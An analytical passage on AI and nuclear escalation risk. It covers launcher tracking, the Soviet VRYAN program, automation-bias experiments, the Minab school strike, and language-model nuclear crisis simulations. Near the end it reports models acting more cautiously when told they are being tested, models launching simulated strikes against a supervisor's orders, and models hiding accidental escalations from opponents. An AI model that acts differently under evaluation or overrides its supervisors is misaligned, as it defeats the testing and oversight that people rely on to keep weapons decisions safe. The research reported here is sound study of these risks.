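No government knows the true value of *p* for its own forces, because rivals keep their best sensors and software secret and successful tracking in peacetime may leave no trace. Governments therefore have to act on estimates, and a cautious government will assume that its rival is better at tracking than it has admitted. If leaders believe that *p* is 0.95, they have the same reasons to build more weapons or to fire early in a crisis whether or not they are right.

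Soviet planners made an error of this kind in 1983, when NATO was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The missile had a range of 1,800 km and could not have reached Moscow from its planned bases. Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 km, and the Soviets calculated that it would reduce the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes.

Chen and Zhu praised better reconnaissance, but in the same report they argued that AI can destabilise without destroying a country's ability to retaliate, because weakening the credibility of retaliation is enough. They noted that American work on tracking mobile launchers had already increased Chinese and Russian concerns. Such concerns might push states to strike first, or to build more dangerous weapons and field unsafe AI systems.

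Geist and Lohn suggest that a tracking system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works. An attacker might be able to locate all the launchers for only a few minutes at a time, and would feel pressure to strike before losing track of them. The defender, knowing this, might fire first. The experts at their workshops agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, before either side understands its limits.

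Russia may already have reacted to worries about its mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn think these worries helped lead it to invest in the Sarmat, a large missile kept in a silo. The silo is an easy target, so Russia would have to defend it or launch the missile early in an attack. They also see the planned nuclear-armed underwater drone now called Poseidon as a way to retaliate after an American first strike. Some states might respond by automating retaliation, which would create other dangers.

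Hiding weapons better is a less dangerous response, and Chen and Zhu recommend deception as one way to do it. However, decoys that fool an attacker's software will also fool software that counts launchers for a treaty. A country that hides its weapons better will therefore find it harder to prove that it isn't building more of them or preparing to use them.

Rivals could try to agree not to hunt each other's missile submarines. Vaddi thinks this is conceivable in calmer times but doubts that the United States would accept it. The United States wants its rivals to feel secure enough not to fire first, but if a nuclear war began, it would want to be able to find and destroy their remaining weapons.

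### Conventional drones against nuclear bombers

AI used in a conventional war can also threaten nuclear forces. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields across Russia with 117 drones in Operation Spider Web. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) states that the drones had been trained with AI and reportedly cost at most a few thousand dollars each. Ukraine was apparently targeting aircraft that had fired cruise missiles at it, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers it disabled could also carry nuclear weapons.

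Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response, and some military bloggers demanded one, though officials did not. Ukraine reportedly had not told the United States about the operation beforehand, but Moscow might still have concluded that Western governments had helped attack its nuclear forces, which could have led to inadvertent escalation. Russia's nuclear doctrine had listed drone attacks among the possible grounds for nuclear use since 2024, according to SIPRI.

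Ukraine's Operation Spider Web showed that cheap drones can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft. It is much weaker evidence that AI can find hidden weapons, because the bombers were parked in the open at known airfields. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so it had no urgent reason to fear losing its second-strike capability. The same attack on a country with a small arsenal could have been far more dangerous.

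### VRYAN and the war scare of 1983

Intelligence software can also mislead the government that owns it. In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began developing a computer program called VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack, and it put the program into use in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without such a program. Most public information about VRYAN comes from the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which relied partly on defectors and other secret sources.

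VRYAN combined 40,000 pieces of military, political and economic data, each with its own weight. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date. The program gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and calculated a score for the Soviet Union. The program's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. At 40 the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee its security.

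The choice of data reflected the KGB's existing fears. The program reportedly used the factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War, which ended before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. Its analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. A low score could show that the Soviet Union was falling behind, but it was a warning of attack only under that assumption.

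In a parallel effort called Operation RYaN, KGB agents tried to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, under orders to make this their "main objective" (National Security Archive, 2018). People with such orders are likely to report every ambiguous sign of preparation and have little reason to report that nothing is happening. It is unclear how much of their reporting went into the computer program, but leaders who wanted to check its warnings against human sources would have been relying on a biased sample.

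Tension peaked in November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, when NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practise releasing nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers in charge noticed unusual Soviet activity but did not respond. The advisory board credits their restraint with reducing the danger, but adds that they acted on instinct because nobody had told them what such activity might mean.

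Historians still disagree about how close this came to war. The National Security Archive found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but ample evidence that the wider confrontation had made war by miscalculation more likely. VRYAN's role is also uncertain. The Politburo received the program's results about once a month, but the advisory board could not tell how much they influenced the Politburo's thinking and found no link between the program and military plans. Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including the Pershing missiles and hostile American speeches, so VRYAN probably reinforced their fear more than it caused it.

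VRYAN is a difficult case for the view that AI is safe as long as it supports human decisions. The Politburo was free to ignore the score and had weeks to think about it. The score may even have been right that Soviet power was declining relative to American power, but it could not show whether the United States intended to attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe this as the difference between a puzzle, which more data can solve, and a mystery, such as another government's intentions. Modern software could process far more data than VRYAN and learn its own weights, but like warning software, it would have no real attacks of this kind to learn from.

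American intelligence also misjudged intentions, but in the opposite direction and without such a program. In May and August 1984 it told President Reagan that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States, and dismissed their statements to the contrary as propaganda. The advisory board later found that the evidence had not justified such certainty. It recommended that analysts set out every major explanation of what they see, estimate how likely each one is, and say what would happen if the government wrongly rejected it. An AI system that reads satellite images could present its findings in this way, whereas a single score like VRYAN's leaves out alternatives that leaders need to consider.

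## How advice from a machine can become the decision

Soviet leaders were free to ignore VRYAN's score, and leaders will usually be free to ignore advice from newer software too. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* expects human decisions to remain central to crisis management even when algorithms assist them. But someone with full authority to refuse a machine's advice can still approve whatever it produces. They may trust it too much, have no time to check it, see only the options it has selected, hear the same output from several advisers, or lack the skill to disagree.

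Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats automation bias, or over-reliance on the machine, as the chief danger when people and machines work together, and warns that it could cause inadvertent escalation. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers have tested for both in experiments on military tasks.

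### How often people follow bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from the wings and tail of pictured aircraft whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. After most answers, they received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was correct.

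Participants changed their answers after 23% of the suggestions. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The 16% is uncertain because very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both factual questions about it correctly. Changing an answer was often right, since about half of the suggestions were correct.

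In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and counted mistakes directly. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Except for the practice scores, the results in the table come from rounds in which participants received AI advice and could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

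| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which they switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong (95% confidence interval) | 8% (4 to 12%) | 18% (15 to 21%) |
| Rounds in which they did not switch after correct AI advice | 44% | 45% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Skill may explain part of the gap, since the civilians' practice scores were hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by accepting advice. But the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it.

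Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That conclusion looks too strong. The row covers 516 of the cadets' rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which cadets had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

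*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used participants who were closer to real operations. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of an AI system for choosing targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Automation bias is therefore not inevitable, and soldiers may become more sceptical as the stakes rise. However, caution is simpler in targeting, where it means holding fire, than in nuclear warning. A warning crew that doubts its software may prevent an accidental war, or it may fail to report a real attack.

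The two aircraft studies may underestimate how often a warning crew would follow wrong output. Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a warning crew sees the software's output first and has no earlier answer to defend. The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, while a missile-warning system would almost always be right about ordinary launches. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation research finding that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

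### Too little time to check

In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, so participants often could not check the advice they were given. They changed their answers about four percentage points more often than in the easier rounds, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. People seem to rely more on advice when they can't check it.

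Air defence crews face the same problem with live weapons. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries accidentally shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The Patriot units made the problem worse by relying on the automated settings by default.

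The organisation chose that practice before any crew saw a target. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about AI, noting that procedures can require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A careful operator with no personal bias would still act on wrong output by following such procedures. So when a government says that humans review an AI system's warnings, its written procedures matter as much as the reviewers' attitudes. Reviewers may have orders to accept a high-confidence warning unless they have positive evidence against it, and they may have no way to find any in a few minutes.

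### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the Iran war, a 20-person Army unit using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. This greatly improves efficiency but leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

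One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab. Two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, at least 120 of them children. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation drawing on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

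The site therefore entered Maven with its old military label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information, although it is unclear why. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

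Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Former military officials agree that humans rather than AI were at fault, and point to the outdated data that people had supplied (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The Pentagon began its full inquiry in March. By September, officials were saying it had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The published explanations could therefore change.

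If the press accounts are right, the wrong label came from people, and Maven passed it on. The strike is weak evidence that AI judges targets badly, but better evidence that staff may rely on software for a check that nobody has assigned to it. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues tested only errors in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, so their low figure for the cadets gives no reassurance about cases like Minab. Nobody can tell from the published accounts how much Maven mattered, because the rush to strike and the staff cuts happened at the same time.

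Unlike staff who have to approve hundreds of targets, a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons makes one decision, knows how serious it is, and chooses among options that planners and lawyers reviewed long before. Many of the causes of the error at Minab came from the scale and pace of the bombing and would not apply to a nuclear decision. But similar errors could still affect one in two ways.

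First, a crew that has learned to expect an alert whenever a sensor is faulty may take the absence of an alert as proof that the sensor works. Second, the same kind of targeting error could occur in a conventional war against a state that, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons. SIPRI points out that Russia's Iskander launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear missiles. If a database still listed a unit as conventional after it had taken on a nuclear role, AI-assisted planners might bomb it without knowing they were attacking nuclear forces.

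### Options that never reach the decision-maker

People who review a list of recommendations can reject items, but they don't see what the software left out. Suppose a program generates 12 possible responses to a reported attack, ranks them by how many enemy missiles each would destroy, and shows the president the top three. Waiting for more information destroys no missiles, so it would never appear. The president could still choose to wait, but would have to think of it unprompted while looking at three detailed plans for a strike.

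Human planners also narrow a president's options when they prepare the "black book", but they do so long before a crisis. Software could narrow the options during the crisis itself, using a ranking rule whose effects nobody had foreseen. SIPRI warns more generally that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. This is plausible, but the aircraft experiments don't test it, because participants always chose between the same two answers. A partial remedy would be to require every display to include waiting as an option and describe its consequences in as much detail as those of the strikes.

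### Several advisers and one model

Leaders often protect themselves against one person's mistake by asking several people. This works only if the advisers have different sources. Suppose an attack and a false alarm seem equally likely, and each of three advisers is right 90% of the time. If they reach their views independently and all report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 99.9% (0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³)). If all three are repeating the output of one model that is right 90% of the time, the leader hears the same unanimous advice, but the chance is only 90%.

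An incident during the Iran war shows how a model's output can pass for a human analyst's work. In September 2026 CNN reported, citing four unnamed sources, that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

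Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source said that it "almost started a war", though boarding a ship would not necessarily have led to fighting. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. If the account is accurate, this is close to what Shanahan feared when he warned that text drafted by a language model could enter nuclear planning unlabelled. The chatbot had only been supporting an analyst, but by the time its conclusion reached commanders, it looked like the analyst's own finding from several kinds of evidence.

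Human checking did stop the operation, which supports keeping people involved. But it came very late, and a nuclear warning would leave no comparable time to reconsider. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials familiar with the government's AI systems said there was no single standard for checking information the systems produce. A simple first step would be to label every machine-written finding and keep the label attached as the finding moves between reports.

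### A better machine that nobody checks

A more accurate machine can leave a country no safer if people stop checking it. Suppose an old warning system produces 100 false alarms over some period and its crews catch 90% of them, so ten reach national leaders. A new system produces only ten false alarms over the same period, but the crews trust it so much that they pass on all ten, and leaders receive as many false alarms as before.

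If a system produces *F* false alarms and crews catch a share *c* of them, *F*(1 − *c*) get through. If a new system produces only *F*/*k* false alarms, crews must catch a share of at least 1 − *k*(1 − *c*), or more will get through than before. The table gives this minimum for crews that were good and crews that were excellent at catching the old system's false alarms.

| False alarms from the new system | Minimum catch rate if crews used to catch 90% | Minimum catch rate if crews used to catch 99% |
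|---|---|---|
| 2 times fewer | 80% | 98% |
| 5 times fewer | 50% | 95% |
| 10 times fewer | 0% | 90% |
| 100 times fewer | Better even with no checking | 0% |

The new system is an improvement as long as checking stays above the minimum. Suppose the old system produced 100 false alarms and the new one produces ten. If crews still caught 90% of them, only one would get through instead of ten. The danger is greatest where the old crews were excellent and the new software is only modestly better. A government that tested only the software would miss this danger, because the software would have improved.

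Crews could also catch a smaller share of false alarms without becoming less careful. Suppose 90 of the old system's 100 false alarms were obvious, such as readings from a broken sensor, and ten looked just like an attack. Crews caught the 90 and missed the ten. If the new software removes exactly the obvious ones, crews will see only the ten they could not recognise, and their catch rate will fall from 90% to zero. Greater vigilance would not help, because crews would need information that the software doesn't have, such as a diplomatic notice or a call to another command.

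As in warhead maintenance, rare errors also give people little practice at catching mistakes. A system with one false alarm per 10,000 days produces one about every 27 years, and a system ten times better produces one about every 270 years. Most officers would finish their careers without ever having been right to doubt it. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment gives some indirect evidence that practice matters. Participants who got every practice question wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. SIPRI lists the loss of operators' skills among the technical problems of military AI, but no one seems to have published a measurement of it in warning crews.

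### Do the remedies work?

The most encouraging evidence that training can reduce over-reliance comes from West Point, which teaches all its cadets about AI and its limits. The cadets were much less likely to follow wrong advice than civilians of similar age and education. But Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove the training caused this difference. It wasn't assigned at random, cadets differ from civilians in many other ways, and those surveyed had volunteered in return for a little course credit. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a moderate background in AI deferred to it most, so very short courses might make operators more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

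Exercises could occasionally show crews a convincing but false warning, giving them practice that real operations don't. Instructors could then measure what share of these warnings the crews catch and whether it falls over the years. Instructors would have to keep the exercises strictly separate from live systems to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979.

A second opinion is most useful when the person giving it hasn't seen the machine's answer. One officer could assess the raw satellite data while another reads the software's assessment, and they could compare conclusions before reporting to the president. Because they would work at the same time, this need not take much of the few minutes available. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs against automation bias make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. The review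 supports the idea but covers automation in general, so it can't show how well the method would work when a crew believes missiles are on their way.

Displays can show how uncertain a recommendation is and the reasons for it. In *Black Box Warfare*, adding explanations reduced the Israeli participants' algorithm aversion and led them to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Making people more willing to accept advice helps only if the advice is good, and the paper's abstract doesn't report whether explanations helped participants reject bad recommendations. Kahn and colleagues caution that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

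People respond to information about reliability. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. However, the description was unrelated to whether a given suggestion was correct, so it would have misled anyone who relied on it. An uncertainty figure on a nuclear warning display could mislead people in the same way if engineers had calculated it from ordinary missile tests and it was a poor guide to a real attack.

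After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They may prevent another strike on a site with an outdated label, but they could also strengthen the habit that contributed to the strike if staff assume that any target without a flag is safe to attack. To find out, the military would have to record the errors that both the software and the staff missed. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

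Keeping AI out would not remove human error. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Closer attention to the system might have saved the airliner. The aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003, by contrast, might have been saved if operators had relied less on automation. Training operators only to distrust machines would therefore replace accidents like the Patriot shootdowns with accidents like the one involving the *Vincennes*.

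A country that is confident of its second-strike capability can tolerate a missed warning better than a false one, so it can train its crews and design its procedures to treat the machine's warnings with doubt. A country that expects to lose most of its weapons in a first strike has more reason to act on a warning and will find it harder to give its crews time to disagree with the machine.

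## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The danger of people over-relying on a machine depends on what it advises. To find out what language models would advise in a nuclear crisis, researchers put them in simulated crises and record their choices. In some experiments most models readily use nuclear weapons, and in others they hardly ever do, even when the same models are tested. The rules of each game and the wording of its prompts seem to explain much of the difference.

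### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 in a 14-day simulation. One model at a time played all eight countries, and each day every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, even when the simulation began without a conflict, though nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained on human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind those people prefer.

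*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear, and the models and experts agreed on about half of them. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked directly for a team's decision or had the model first write out a discussion among the team's members.

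*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) partially repeated the first experiment using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, and the share of games with nuclear actions fell from about six in ten to none. Making the model's output less random also cut the score, by up to 48%.

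Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for limits on language models in national security. Their results show that careful users can restrain a model, but a user who wanted aggressive advice could presumably steer the model towards it. The game also didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

### A tournament between models

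In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

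The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count towards victory. The game also simulated accidents by giving any nuclear move a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that made the move learned that the extra escalation was unintended.

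Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Peters repeats this as AI using nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts, while *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's own summary, describes the models as threatening nuclear strikes in 95% of them. The figure may overstate actual use because it seems to include every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on the game's scale, and two of those actions are only threats against cities. Payne writes that states made such threats three times without any nuclear use behind them. If this happened in three separate games in which no state went on to use a nuclear weapon, the true figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%, which is still very high.

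All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action (a final warning in one case and tactical strikes in the other), and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. A LessWrong critique uses this ratio in its mock-headline title, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, to show how much the accident rule shaped the results.

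At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Real leaders would have strong reasons to explain an accidental nuclear strike, but in this game a model could gain from letting its opponent think it was reckless.

None of the models made a concession, even when losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that models may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that conceding meant losing territory, and territory decided the winner.

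### Did deadlines cause the escalation?

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied the most between games. In the nine games without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models and rarely went beyond nuclear posturing. In the twelve games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of its eight matches and crossed the threshold for nuclear use in all eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained may become dangerous when time is short.

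The games with deadlines had more alarming scenarios than those without. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would end the nation's independence, so players had to consider all options. A model that used nuclear weapons in these games may have been responding to the scenario rather than the deadline.

Two pieces of evidence support Payne's interpretation. In a contest over mining rights, with a story that did not mention nuclear weapons, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and launched a limited nuclear strike to avoid losing everything. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the story about an imminent attack, when no deadline was enforced. A better test would run each story many times with and without a deadline, changing nothing else.

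Escalation also varied with the opponent. In a scenario about keeping allies loyal, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against major cities within 16 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so chance could account for some of this difference.

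Other researchers have seen less escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson had expected more escalation because of the work of Rivera and Payne, so they gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes.

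### The same models in different tests

Two experiments from August 2026 used some of the same models and got almost opposite results.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest with a country without nuclear weapons. A launch would win immediately, and the other country could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that the nuclear-armed country's leaders expected to win, and left civilians and ethics out of the prompt. Touchent presented the choice as a game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons.

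*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. This test had no scores or winner. The researchers asked each model every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

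| Model | Launched when already winning (Touchent, English) | Launched when level (Touchent, English) | Recommended nuclear use (Jensen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | Under 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | Under 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 100% | 1.9% |

A language model therefore has no single rate of nuclear use that a government could look up before buying it. These three models launched when the prompt let them win by launching without penalty, and almost never did when they had to judge a crisis that had no score. Even under the same rules, Claude Opus 4.6's launch rate in English depended on whether its side was losing. It launched in 90% of runs when losing and never when winning or level.

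In the test by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons much more often than using them. Depending on the model, 8 to 22% of answers recommended a threat. The answers also varied by country. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. For example, a quarter of the China answers that the researchers read closely referred to its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

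The answers were also unstable. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is probably partly because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that makes answers fairly random, but a military user could easily run a model in similar conditions. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who wants that answer and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and could then show only that answer to a commander.

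### Small changes in wording

Touchent found that the language of the prompt could determine whether a model launched a strike. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test with an English prompt, telling the model to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave 37%. When it reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up the moral consequences of a strike, which the prompt had not mentioned. GPT-5.2 and several other models launched in nearly every run in any language.

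Models also change their answers when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The question did not involve nuclear weapons. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The number of models that gave most weight to civilian casualties was 12 with the added sentence, whereas 17 gave most weight to the chance of success without it.

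This is a problem for any government that tests a model before using it, because the model may appear cautious when it detects a test and then give different advice once deployed. Chupilkin's sentence was unusually direct, so it is not yet known whether subtler signs of a test have the same effect.

### From a game to a military headquarters

In all these experiments, the model's choice was the final result, but in practice people would read its advice before acting on it. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

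*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on models that could act on their own. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. The finding is a good argument against giving a model control of weapons, but it is less relevant to a model that can only write advice.

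The roles that researchers assign can make models more aggressive. Payne told the models that one of his two leaders was unpredictable, tolerated high risk and decided intuitively and with bravado. Gemini, which Payne nicknames "The Madman", repeated parts of this description in its private reasoning and described its unpredictability as a tool. Payne points out that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive habits. That is good evidence that the roles don't explain the differences between models, but the roles may still have made all three more aggressive.

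Fixed lists of actions also leave out much of what an adviser does. None of the options in the test by Jensen and colleagues let a model ask for more information or suggest consulting allies. When the researchers repeated a sample of the escalation questions with "none of the above" added, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all topics, models mostly used it to combine the existing options or attach conditions to them.

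A military tool may behave differently from the public model it is based on, because it has its own instructions, documents and software. Its developers could make it more cautious, as Elbaum and Panter did, or remove the training that makes some public models refuse to answer questions about nuclear strikes. Only tests of the finished tool could show which had happened.

It is also unclear whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that recent studies had shown they are, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players, and the experts in the 2024 comparison had no nuclear options. Some human teams used nuclear weapons in Schneider's war game about cyberattacks, but its rules were too different for a direct comparison. Pranay Vaddi added that the result depends on a game's purpose. For instance, a game about how to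 end a nuclear war has to begin with nuclear use.

Because a model's recommendation depends so much on wording, a president can't tell whether it would have been the opposite if a staff officer had asked the question differently. Staff could reduce this problem by asking the question in several ways and reporting every answer.

### Rehearsing crises in peacetime

Simulating crises may be more useful long before a real crisis than during one. Leo Keay, writing for RUSI, argues that highly capable AI could contribute most to stability by exploring how crises might unfold. Keay supplied a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and findings from war games, and had it weigh escalation against restraint. He then ran hundreds of simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035.

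In these simulations, countries tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually stayed limited and rarely brought a clear victory. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. This agreement is encouraging, but the results are only partly independent because the model had received findings from human war games. A stronger test would be whether the model could predict the results of exercises that neither its training nor its instructions had covered.

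Using language models to simulate nuclear crises is a form of decision support. Planners have months to examine the results, can discard any of them, and can test a surprising one in an exercise with people. They also have few real crises to learn from, so even an imperfect simulation may expose an assumption that nobody had questioned.

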